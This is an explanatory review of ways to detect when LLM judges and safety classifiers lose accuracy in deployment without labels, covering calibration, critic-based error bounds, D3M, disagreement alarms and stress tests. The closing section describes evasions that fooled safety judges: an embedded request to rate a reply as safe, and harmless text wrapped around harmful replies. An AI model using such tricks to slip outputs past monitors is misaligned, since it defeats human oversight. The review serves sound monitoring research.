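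Suppose a judge states a confidence of 0.95 for 70% of development cases, 0.9 for 25% and 0.8 for 5%. If its error rate is 15%, no threshold puts 15% of cases below it, because the share jumps from 5% to 30%. The team could reach 15% by randomly counting 40% of the cases at 0.9 as below the threshold, but this only makes the development figures match and does not help the judge distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

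Confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing correct judgments from incorrect ones. In Alves and Vermeersch's study, stated confidence had a calibration error of only 7 points, but its AUROC was close to chance. In the extreme case, a judge always states 0.81 and is right 81% of the time. If its accuracy falls to 50% in deployment and it still states 0.81, average confidence, difference of confidences and ATC with random tie-breaking all estimate its accuracy at 81%.

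Other sources of confidence were more informative. Alves and Vermeersch's linear classifier, trained on the model's final internal state, reached an AUROC of about 0.88. Token probabilities reached 0.80 when averaged over the short answer alone, but 0.64 over all the generated text. For closed models that provide neither, classifiers trained only on the question, context and answer also reached 0.80. These figures come mostly from one reading-comprehension data set, and the paper reports only modest transfer to others.

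The judges in Afrin and Shihab's eight-task study also stated their confidence, which had an average AUROC of 0.61. AUROC changed by an average of 0.12 between development and deployment tasks, so a threshold that suits one task may work poorly on another. Missing confidence scores, which the researchers replaced with 0.5, can also distort ATC's estimate. The share of missing scores in the study ranged from 2% to 11%. If rewording the prompt raised the share from 2% to 11%, the estimated accuracy could fall by up to 9 points even if no verdict changed.

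### The missing test

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of ATC or difference of confidences on a language-model judge under shift. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) studies judges' confidence but assumes the data distribution stays fixed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests shifts between languages and between tasks, but on models that answer questions. When the language changed, its method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

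*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) observes that researchers usually rely on judges to estimate the performance of other language models without labels, which may partly explain the gap. That approach doesn't help when the judge's own accuracy is in question.

Afrin and Shihab's records contain the scores and labels needed for a first test. But each task has only 40 items, so a judge's accuracy on one task, measured from the labels, would have a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. That is larger than most of the errors Garg and colleagues reported for ATC.

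## Detecting deterioration in deployment without labels

A team may only need a warning that its judge has become less accurate than it was in development, not an estimate of its accuracy in deployment, because people can then start labelling. Many monitoring tools test whether the inputs have changed rather than whether the judge has become less accurate.

Suppose code falls from 20% to 10% of the answers that the chat-and-code judge grades, and nothing else changes. The judge's wrong verdicts fall from 20% to 15%, because it does worse on code than on chat. A test that compares the inputs will still raise an alarm if it has enough data, because it looks for any difference. Suppose instead that 2% of the answers are of a new kind that the judge always gets wrong. A batch of 50 answers contains one of them on average, so the test will probably find nothing. But if the new answers are harmful,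 they could account for most of the harm in the data.

### Looking for a plausible critic

A better monitor would react only to changes that could make the judge wrong. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for such changes by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on development data and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment data. If such a critic exists, the development data give little reason to trust the deployed classifier over the critic where they disagree.

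The disagreement discrepancy between a classifier h and a critic h′ is

Δ(h, h′) = (share of deployment inputs on which they disagree) − (share of development inputs on which they disagree).

If the critic gave every input its true label, every disagreement would be an error by h. The deployment error of h is therefore its development error plus Δ(h, true labels). A team can't calculate this without deployment labels. But if the critic it finds has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels do, then

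deployment error ≤ development error + Δ(h, critic).

Suppose code rises from 20% to 30% of the chat-and-code judge's answers, and the critics' only input is whether an answer is chat or code. The best critic agrees with the judge on all chat and disagrees on all code, so its discrepancy is 10%. Adding the judge's development error of 20% gives a bound of 30%. The true error is 25% under covariate shift and 30% under label shift, so the bound holds in both cases.

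To find a critic for yes/no verdicts, the team trains a classifier to reproduce the judge's verdicts on development inputs and reverse them on deployment inputs. The team then measures the discrepancy on held-out inputs and adds √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ)/(2nm)) for sampling error, where n and m are the numbers of development and deployment inputs and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 inputs of each type and δ = 0.01, this adds 11 percentage points.

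A critic that could tell every deployment input from the development inputs would agree with the judge on all the development data and disagree on all the deployment data, making the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restrict the critic to linear functions of the classifier's internal features or output scores.

They tested the method on 11 image datasets. The table shows the average gap between each method's predicted error and the true error, in percentage points, and how often the true error was no higher than predicted. The last column is for classifiers that had learned to represent development and deployment data alike, as DIAL's reward models do.

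| Method | Average gap | True error no higher than predicted | Same, aligned classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Critic using output scores | 15.0 | 99% | 75% |
| Critic using output scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 42% |

ATC's estimates were closer to the true error on average, but for the ordinary classifiers they were too low in 70% of cases. The critic's bound is more cautious but often very loose. With internal features, it was on average 28 points above the true error.

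### When the search misses the true labels

The bound can fail if the true labels have a larger discrepancy than the critic. Under conditional shift, this can happen even with a perfect search. Suppose the mix of answers stays the same, but changed facts make half of the correct chat replies wrong. The chat-and-code judge's error rises from 20% to 56%, but the bound stays at 20% because the inputs are the same, so every critic disagrees with the judge equally often in both data sets.

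Aligning the data sets also limits the discrepancy that the search can find, so a team that has adapted its reward model with DIAL learns less from this check. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be used to tell development from deployment inputs with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. If no classifier of the permitted type can tell them apart with more than 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10%. In the earlier example of the swapped Korean answers, the embeddings match exactly, so every critic has a discrepancy of 0 even though the reward model gets every Korean pair wrong.

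Critics can also be too simple. When Rosenfeld and Garg reduced the number of feature combinations that critics could use, the bounds became tighter and eventually wrong. Very restricted critics also took longer to learn to agree with the classifier on development data. They turned this slower learning into a warning score that needs no labels, which they acknowledge is imperfect.

Their main argument for the method is that the true labelling is probably simple. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the development labels implies a low error for the classifier, the error can be high only if the true rule is very complex, which they consider less likely than a low error. They add that nobody chooses the deployment data or the true labels to defeat the classifier. That assumption is less convincing for safety judges, because an attacker may shape outputs to get past them.

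### D3M's three stages

Rosenfeld and Garg's method needs the development data during monitoring and a new critic for each batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which avoids both. It produces an alarm instead of an error bound, and it works in three stages:

1. Training: a neural network learns from labelled development data to turn each input into a list of numbers. A final Bayesian layer turns these into a bell curve of possible scores for each class, instead of a single score. The deployed model averages over these curves and chooses the most probable class.
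2. Calibration: the monitor takes a batch of held-out development inputs, without their labels. For each input, it draws scores from the curves, converts them to probabilities and draws a verdict at random. It does this 5,000 times for the batch and records the highest share of verdicts that differ from the deployed model's. Repeating the process for 1,000 resampled batches gives 1,000 of these maximums, and their 90th percentile becomes the alarm threshold.
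3. Deployment: the monitor calculates the same maximum for a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs and raises an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

Suppose a batch contains 20 answers, and each drawn verdict has a 10% chance of differing from the deployed one. The highest of the 5,000 disagreement counts is usually 8 or 9, and the 90th percentile of this maximum is 9. If the chance of disagreement rises to 20% in deployment, the maximum reaches 9 in practically every batch and triggers the alarm.

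With so few answers, though, the false-alarm rate is hard to control. In this example, 26% of unchanged batches also reach 9, but fewer than 4% exceed it, so the rate depends on whether a tie counts as an alarm. It does in the paper's practical method but not in its idealised algorithm.

According to the published formulas, D3M draws the verdict for each input independently, so the result depends only on how uncertain the model is about each input, not on whether any single alternative model could produce all the disagreements. If the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of input, few drawn verdicts will differ and D3M will probably raise no alarm. Confidence-based estimates of accuracy have the same weakness.

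### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees apply to an idealised D3M that searches all models with sufficiently low development error for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They cover yes/no verdicts and assume that the true labelling is among the models the search can consider. They also assume that the true labelling stays the same between development and deployment, which rules out conditional shift. Under these assumptions, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level, such as 10%, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training examples grows.

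Nguyen and colleagues use "false alarm" in an unusual sense. They call a shift deteriorating if some alternative model with a low enough development error disagrees with the deployed model more often in deployment than in development. Suppose deployment adds a new kind of answer that the judge always gets right. An alternative model that gets all of these answers wrong can fit the development data just as well as the judge does. The shift then counts as deteriorating, so an alarm would not count as false, even though the judge has become more accurate.

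A lemma in the paper is meant to connect the definition to real deterioration. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's development error and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two input distributions. This condition cannot be met, because disagreement can rise by at most κ. Total variation distance is the largest change in frequency for any set of inputs, and the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set. The opposite implication does hold under the paper's assumptions, because if the model has really become worse, the true labelling is an alternative that satisfies the definition.

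Even the idealised monitor can miss a real decline. If models are allowed a development error of up to 10%, an alternative model can disagree with the deployed one on up to 20% of development cases, because each may be wrong on a different 10%. If the highest possible disagreement in deployment is no greater than in development, the detection rate stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the monitor processes. Such misses are less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

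### Detection rates and noise

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, newly collected photographs similar to the CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17). The table shows the share of batches that each method flagged at a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. The first two methods compare inputs, and the third compares the model's outputs. Detectron trains models to disagree on each new batch. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over ten runs of D3M.

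| Method | Heart, 10 inputs | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier two-sample test | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Deep-kernel test | 9% | 27% | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% (19) | 69% (33) | 40% (10) | 74% (12) | 89% (20) | 99% (2) |

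On CIFAR-10.1, the two input tests flagged at most 5% of the batches of 50 images, although the shift reduces accuracy. D3M flagged 74%. With batches of 200 inputs, it flagged at least 99% on all three datasets.

D3M's results varied widely between runs, especially on the heart data, where average detection fell from 38% with 10 patients to 25% with 20. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this as a shortcoming. The detection rates also favour D3M because the researchers chose its settings partly for high detection. They also kept running it until they had ten runs with false-alarm rates below 10%, and excluded the others from the results. A team can measure false alarms on held-out development inputs, but to choose settings for high detection it needs examples of a shift it already knows is harmful.

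A fourth dataset, with more than 200,000 hospital patients, included both kinds of shift. A model trained on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little or no performance in later years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, did clearly worse as the share of patients over 85 grew. Every method detected that change, so this second result gives no reason to prefer D3M to a simple test of the inputs.

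### Monitoring by feature attributions

Another way to ignore irrelevant changes is to monitor how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. *Explanation Shift* (2023) proposes comparing these contributions, called feature attributions, between training data and new data. Mougan Navarro (2025) develops the method further in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. The method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart, and an AUROC well above 0.5 means the attributions have changed.

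Suppose a judge's score is an answer's clarity minus its length, both measured in points. If both rise by one point, the score stays the same, but the amounts attributed to clarity and length both change. Monitoring the attributions could therefore catch a change that monitoring the scores would miss. If the judge doesn't use the answer's language, a change from English to Korean alone doesn't affect the attributions.

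The alarm still doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, because the longer answers may deserve the scores they get. The attributions depend only on the inputs and the model, so they cannot detect a change in the labels alone. Mougan Navarro tested the method on tabular data, such as census records, and leaves its use on images and language an open question. A judge's input is free text without fixed columns, so a team would first have to decide what counts as a feature.

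### Changed users or faulty data

The same change in a model's inputs can come from a different population or from a fault in how the data reach the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because the system fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros, which has no effect on who leaves.

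The table shows the error in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. Importance weighting treats the change as a new mix of users. Optimal transport pairs new records with labelled ones and carries the labels over, as if only the recorded values had changed.

| Real cause | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
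| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption about the cause is right, but does worse than assuming no change when that assumption is wrong. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce any known data fault on labelled development data, then use the unaffected features to reweight those data for changes in the population. They run the model on the result to estimate its current performance. With missing data in the subscriber example, their estimates of F1 were off by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.11 for assuming no change. For loan defaults, assuming no change was slightly better.

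In a 12-week illustration, a failed match affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would have improved performance very little, so the size of a change was a poor guide to the damage. The method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. All the injected faults were simulated, and most of the experiments assumed the team had already identified them.

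The approach could work for judges too. If a bug cuts off long answers before they reach the judge, the team can cut off its labelled development answers in the same way, run the judge again and compare its verdicts with the existing labels. The labels remain valid because they describe the full answers. If users are instead asking for shorter answers, this test would give the wrong estimate.

### Monitors for language-model judges

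Published tests of these methods use image, health or other tabular classifiers, and as of October 2026 none appears to cover a language-model judge. D3M would also need labelled data to train its final layer and access to the judge's internal activations, which rules out most closed models.

Current monitoring of language models relies on labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge for which people label about 300 outputs a week, with extra attention to new items. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with labels from other models to monitor a question-answering language model.

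*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitors whether the judge itself has changed, for example because its provider replaced the underlying model. The current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Since the answers and labels never change, only a change in the judge can systematically alter the gap between its scores and the human ones.

Li's test works like a series of bets that the gap has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses each stake using only past results. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected wealth never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. But an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams. False alarms also accumulate when D3M checks are repeated. With one independent batch a day and a 10% false-alarm rate, the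 chance of at least one in 30 days is 96%.

The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. But the fixed answers don't test how an unchanged judge handles new kinds of answers. If the judge wrongly gives these low scores, deployment scores fall while scores on the fixed set stay the same, and Li's rule attributes the fall to the system that wrote the answers.

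## Proving from disagreement that a judge must be wrong

The statistical tests in the previous section can all raise false alarms, but some conclusions about judges are certain even without labels. If two judges give the same output different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) extends this reasoning from single outputs to accuracy requirements. A team states how accurate each judge has to be, then checks, for every possible number of harmful outputs, whether all the judges could meet the requirement. If there is no number for which they all could, at least one judge fails it.

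### Two judges and 100 outputs

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 outputs, and the team requires each judge to have a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80%. Let Q be the unknown number of harmful outputs. A judge that meets the requirement flags at least 80% of the harmful outputs, so it flags at least 0.8Q outputs in total. At most, it flags all the harmful outputs and 20% of the harmless ones, which is Q + 0.2 × (100 − Q) = 0.8Q + 20 outputs.

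If one judge flags 10 outputs, it can meet the requirement only if Q is at most 12. If the other flags 60, it can meet the requirement only if Q is at least 50. No value of Q satisfies both conditions, so at least one judge fails, and both fail if Q is between 13 and 49.

If the judges flag 10 and 25 outputs, there is no alarm. The judge with 25 flags can meet the requirement only if Q is between 7 and 31, so both judges could meet it if Q is between 7 and 12.

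In general, if sensitivity and specificity must both be at least r, the alarm goes off when the judges' flag rates differ by more than 1 − r, though rounding to whole outputs can trigger it slightly earlier. Judges can disagree a lot without reaching this limit. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI looked for contradictions in privacy policies and flagged 6.5%, 13.0% and 16.4% of cases in one collection. The highest rate is two and a half times the lowest, but the difference is only 9.9 points, which would trigger the alarm if r were 95% but not if it were 80%.

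The alarm uses no development data and requires no assumption about the type of shift, so it remains valid even under conditional shift. It can avoid the assumption that an accuracy estimate needs because it is never used to show that a judge is accurate.

### Counting the outputs that both judges flag

The basic alarm uses only each judge's total number of flags. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that comparing the judges' verdicts on each output can reveal a failure that the totals miss.

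If 10 outputs are harmful, the judges with 10 and 25 flags must each catch at least 8 of them to meet the 80% requirement, so both must catch at least 6 of the same outputs. This minimum is never below 6 for any Q from 7 to 12. If the two judges have 5 or fewer flagged outputs in common, at least one of them therefore fails the requirement, even though their flag totals alone don't show it.

### Three models grading arithmetic

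Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj tested the basic alarm on 281 answers that PaLM 2, a Google language model, gave to multi-step arithmetic problems. Three other models marked each answer correct or incorrect. The requirement was that each model be right about more than half of the incorrect answers and more than half of the correct ones.

Of the 281 answers, 237 were incorrect. The table shows how the judges did, calculated from the published counts, and how many answers would have to be incorrect for each judge's total to be compatible with the requirement.

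| Judge | Answers marked incorrect | Accuracy on incorrect answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Incorrect answers needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 57% | 77% | 12 or more |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 11% | 98% | 53 or fewer |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 89% | 48% | 188 or more |

Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo can't both pass, so the alarm goes off for this pair. It does not go off for either pair that includes Claude Haiku, although each contains a judge that fails. Mistral Large missed 89% of the incorrect answers, but its total is compatible with Claude Haiku's if between 12 and 53 answers were incorrect.

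The experiment shows that the alarm can work on real verdicts, but it's a single example with models that are now old. *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, part of the documentation for Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, notes that such experiments involved very little prompt tuning and were not meant to compare the models. Better prompts might have made the judges' verdicts more similar, whether or not they also made the judges accurate enough.

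### Rechecking the 25 comparisons

The 2025 paper applies the alarm to verdicts with three possible values. The two graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the creators of MT-Bench, a public benchmark. For each pair of answers from the benchmark, they decided whether model A's was better, model B's was better, or the two were tied. Corrada-Emmanuel claims that on 25 pairs, no set of true labels allows both graders to be right more than half the time on every label.

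His own counts contradict this. The table lists how often each combination of verdicts occurred, with one possible set of true labels.

| First grader | Second grader | Number of pairs | Possible true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| Tie | A | 1 | A |
| A | B | 2 | B |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | B | 6 | 4 B, 2 ties |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

With these labels, A is better in 4 pairs, B is better in 16, and 5 are tied. The first grader is right on 75% of the A pairs, 62.5% of the B pairs and all the ties. The second is right on all the A and B pairs and 60% of the ties. Both graders exceed 50% on every label, so the alarm should not go off.

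The paper illustrates its claim with a key of 8 A pairs, 9 B pairs and 8 ties. The claim is true for that key, because the second grader called only 3 ties and so can't have found more than half of the 8. But the alarm requires at least one grader to fail for every possible key. Of the 351 ways to divide 25 pairs among three labels, 25 include every label at least once and allow both graders to pass.

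Raising the requirement above two thirds does trigger the alarm. If the true labels are 6 A, 15 B and 4 ties, both graders can be right on at least two thirds of the pairs with each label. With a higher requirement, at most 5 pairs could truly be A, because the second grader chose A only 4 times. By the same reasoning, at most 14 could be B and at most 4 could be ties. These limits allow only 23 pairs, but there are 25, so at least one grader must fail the requirement.

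*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) repeats the example and claims that any requirement above 46% triggers the alarm, but the same counts show that this is wrong. It also lists the individual verdicts, which give GPT-4 slightly different totals but don't trigger an alarm at 50% either.

Both graders failed the original requirement when measured against the majority view of human experts, so the example shows a missed failure. According to the first paper, one was right on only 25% of the A pairs, and the other on only 14% of the ties.

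### Finding the judge that fails

An alarm doesn't show which judge is faulty. In the example with 10 and 60 flags, the first judge may be missing dozens of harmful outputs, or the second may be flagging dozens of harmless ones.

Knowing roughly how many outputs are harmful can help prove that a judge fails. The documentation of NTQR, Corrada-Emmanuel's software, suggests limiting the search to plausible numbers. If the team knows that fewer than 50 of the 100 outputs are harmful, the judge that flagged 60 must fail. In the arithmetic experiment, knowing that 237 answers were incorrect would prove that Mistral Large fails. It would not prove that GPT-4 Turbo fails, because GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 answers incorrect and could therefore be nearly perfect.

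A few trusted labels can also identify a faulty judge. In the example with 10 and 60 flags, at least 50 outputs were flagged only by the second judge. Each is either a harmful output that the first judge missed or a false alarm by the second. Three misses prove that the first judge fails, because it caught at most 10 harmful outputs, and 10 out of 13 is 77%. Eleven false alarms prove that the second judge fails, because it passed only 40 outputs, so its specificity is at most 40/51, or 78%. Any 13 of these outputs include at least 3 harmful or at least 11 harmless ones, so labelling 13 of them always identifies at least one faulty judge.

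Labels for disputed outputs are less useful for deciding which judge is better overall. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) shows that labelling every item on which two classifiers disagree does not always determine which has the higher F1 score. F1 is twice the number of harmful outputs caught, divided by the sum of the number of outputs flagged and the number that are harmful.

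Suppose one judge flags 30 outputs and another flags 10 of the same 30. The team labels the 20 disputed outputs and finds 5 harmful. Assume no harmful output escaped both judges. If the 10 outputs that both flagged are all harmful, the first judge has an F1 of 0.67 and the second has 0.80. If those 10 are all harmless, the scores are 0.29 and 0. To tell these cases apart, the team would have to label some of the outputs on which the judges agree. This extra labelling is unnecessary when both judges flag the same number of outputs, because the F1 denominators are then equal and the judge that caught more of the disputed harmful outputs has the higher score.

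### Errors that cause no disagreement

Judges that make the same mistakes never trigger the alarm, however inaccurate the judges are. Kohli's nine judges unanimously gave the wrong answer to 29 questions. An attack that gets past one judge may well get past others, so the alarm could miss the failures that matter most to a red team.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj recommend using enough judges that a few failing is more likely than all failing at once. As with majority votes, extra judges help only if they err differently. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four judges tried to identify the step where an AI agent went wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or OpenAI's o3, and the researchers concluded that the panel provided two kinds of opinion rather than four independent ones. Adjusting judges to match their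 panel's consensus, as UDA does, also makes the alarm less likely to go off, even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

NTQR's documentation claims that if one of three judges behaves correctly, an alarm is guaranteed. This is not always true. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are harmful and each judge flags 10. One judge flags exactly the harmful outputs, while the other two flag only harmless ones. The basic alarm can't go off because all three judges flag the same number of outputs.

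### Rare harms

The alarm is weak when harm is rare, because even very different judges then have similar flag rates. The judge in the earlier rare-harm example flagged 600 of 10,000 outputs. Suppose a second judge flags nothing, missing all of the roughly 118 harmful outputs. The flag rates differ by only 6 percentage points. At a requirement of 80%, the alarm would not go off, because both judges could pass if no outputs were harmful and all 600 flags were false alarms.

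The team can make the alarm more useful here in two ways. The first is to set a separate, higher requirement for specificity. If the minimum is 95% and all 10,000 outputs were harmless, the first judge could raise at most 500 false alarms and still pass. It flagged 600, so it can pass only if some outputs were harmful. The second judge can pass only if none were, so at least one judge must fail and the alarm goes off. The second way is to look for one confirmed harmful output in the batch, which would prove that the second judge fails because its sensitivity would be 0%.

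The alarm depends on requirements for both labels, and requiring only a high sensitivity would not work. If the judges have flagged at least one output in common, the outputs they both flagged might be the only harmful ones, in which case both judges would have a sensitivity of 100%.

The software may also mishandle batches that contain no harmful outputs. According to NTQR's documentation, the number of correct verdicts on each label, multiplied by a user-set factor, must be greater than the number of items with that label. This condition is false when both numbers are zero so, taken literally, it would trigger an alarm for two judges that correctly pass a completely harmless batch. A team that uses the alarm on rare harms should test this case first. The package's home page, *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, describes the library as intended for research and education, not as a standalone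 safeguard.

### What the alarm proves

Even a correct alarm applies only to the outputs in the batch. A judge with a long-run sensitivity of 85% has an 18% chance of catching 7 or fewer of 10 harmful outputs if its errors are independent. It would then fail an 80% requirement on that batch, even if it is no worse than it was in development. To conclude that a judge's long-run accuracy is too low, the team also needs a statistical argument.

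The proof also assumes that each output has a correct label. An alarm shows only that no set of labels would let all the judges meet the requirement. The judges may be wrong, or the question may have no single right answer, as when people reasonably disagree about whether a reply is harmful. The human experts in MT-Bench agreed with one another on only about 80% of comparisons.

Corrada-Emmanuel suggests using this limit to test the human labels. Researchers who report how often raters agree could also report the highest accuracy that all of the raters could have reached on every label. For example, if two raters flagged 10 and 60 of the 100 outputs, they could not both have been more than 50% accurate on every label, whatever the true labels are.

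A team can also treat its answer key as one more judge. If comparing two judges raises no alarm but adding the key does, the key or at least one of the judges falls short of the requirement, and the team can't tell which from the counts.

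## Checking an adapted safety score before relying on it

The harm judge in the rare-harm example flagged 600 of 10,000 deployment outputs. Suppose the team now has an adapted judge that also flags 6%, and the developer will restrict the model if more than 2% of its outputs are truly harmful. With the development error rates (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95), the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimated true rate of 1.2%, so the developer would not restrict the model. But both the judge and the outputs have changed since those error rates were measured.

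The developer can instead decide which ranges of error rates are plausible in deployment and calculate the true rate at the extremes of those ranges. The table shows the results for a sensitivity between 0.5 and 1 and a specificity between 0.95 and 1.

| True share of harmful outputs | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.5 | 2.2% | 12% |
| Sensitivity 1 | 1.1% | 6% |

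The true rate is therefore between 1.1% and 12%, so the score is not enough to make the decision. Sampling error in the flag rate widens the range to between 0.6% and 13%.

The lower end depends mainly on the minimum specificity. If the minimum were 0.97, the lower end would be 3.1% and the developer would have to act. If it were 0.94, the lower end would be zero. The upper end assumes no false alarms and depends on the minimum sensitivity. Raising that minimum from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the upper end from 12% to 8%.

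False alarms matter most for this decision. If the specificity is 0.96 or higher, more than 2% of outputs are harmful, whatever the sensitivity. The developer can check this by labelling only flagged outputs, because the true rate exceeds 2% if more than a third of the flags are correct. If 50 of 100 randomly chosen flagged outputs are harmful, the 95% interval for the share of correct flags starts at 40%, so at least 2.4% of all outputs are harmful, and the developer can act without knowing how many harmful outputs the judge missed.

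If few of the flags are correct, whether to rely on the score depends on the harms it misses. A minimum sensitivity of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic, since ShieldGemma missed half the harmful replies that Eiras and colleagues gave it, even before any of the replies were rewritten. The checks below can help a team choose these limits.

### Running the unadapted judge in parallel

A team should keep the old judge and run it on the same outputs as the adapted one. Suppose the old judge flagged 7% of outputs last month and flags 9% this month, while the adapted judge flags 6% this month. The apparent improvement from 7% to 6% comes from the adaptation.

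The adaptation may still be right if it removed false alarms. For example, both judges might flag the same 550 outputs, while the old judge alone flags another 350 and the adapted judge alone flags another 50. At least one judge is wrong about each of the 400 outputs they disagree on, so these are good ones to label. If 10% of the 350 are harmful, the adaptation removed 315 false alarms but missed 35 harmful outputs that the old judge caught.

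OpenAI faced a simpler version of this problem. Williams and colleagues compared several models on a set of difficult prompts, but the graders had changed since OpenAI first published GPT-5's results. They therefore used recomputed GPT-5 rates, so that a difference between graders would not be mistaken for a difference between models.

Running the old and adapted judges in parallel can't reveal harmful outputs that both pass. Such outputs may be common, because the adapted judge usually starts from the same model and development labels as the old one.

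### Planting outputs with known answers

A team can also mix in outputs whose correct verdict it already knows. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a "label flip" test, which rewrites a response to reverse its correct label, for example by making it clearly break the rules, but keeps its topic and general structure. A reliable judge should change its verdict. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting judges, cites an earlier system called FBI that damages good answers in known ways and checks whether judges detect the damage.

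Planting is particularly useful for rare harms, because the team can create as many examples as it needs. If the judge catches 90 of 100 planted harms, the 95% interval for its sensitivity on such outputs is 82% to 95%. Raising the minimum sensitivity from 50% to 82% would lower the upper end of the range from 12% to 7.3%.

That would be justified only if the judge detects real harms as easily as planted ones, and a rewrite that clearly breaks the rules is probably easier to detect. Suppose half of the real harms are blatant and half are subtle, and the judge catches 90% of the blatant ones but 30% of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity to real harms is then 60%, and the upper end should be 10%. Planted outputs can show that the judge has stopped detecting a familiar harm, but they can't test whether it would detect a harm nobody has thought of.

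Planted harmless examples are less useful here. Distinguishing a specificity of 0.95 from 0.96 would take several thousand of them, and they would have to resemble the model's ordinary harmless outputs.

The team should insert the planted examples before any processing, so that they also reveal faults such as a bug that cuts off long answers. It also has to remove them from the results and from any data used for adaptation. If they were left in the results, their 90 extra flags would raise the flag rate in the example from 6.0% to 6.8%.

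### Changing what should not matter

Other tests change something irrelevant and check whether the verdict stays the same. They don't require a trusted label for the original output, but the tester must be confident that the change preserves the correct verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* changes layout, wording and length. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) changes the rubric, the written rules the judge applies. It also proposes a "Judge Card", on which a benchmark would report both its judge's accuracy and how stable the judge is under such changes.

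In the study by Eiras and colleagues, changing only the style of replies raised one judge's miss rate by 24 points. They also tested changes designed to mislead a judge, using the same 50 harmful replies. One added a request to rate the reply as safe, another added a long harmless answer at the end, and a third put harmless answers before and after the reply. The harmful content remained in every case. The table shows the share of harmful replies each judge missed.

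| Judge | Original | Request to rate as safe | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

A judge can do well on one stress test and badly on another. LLaMA Guard missed at most 4% of harmful replies in any of the rewritten styles, but 28% when harmless text was added before and after them. The HarmBench classifier looks the most robust in the table, but its miss rate rose to 94% when Eiras and colleagues made the added text much longer.

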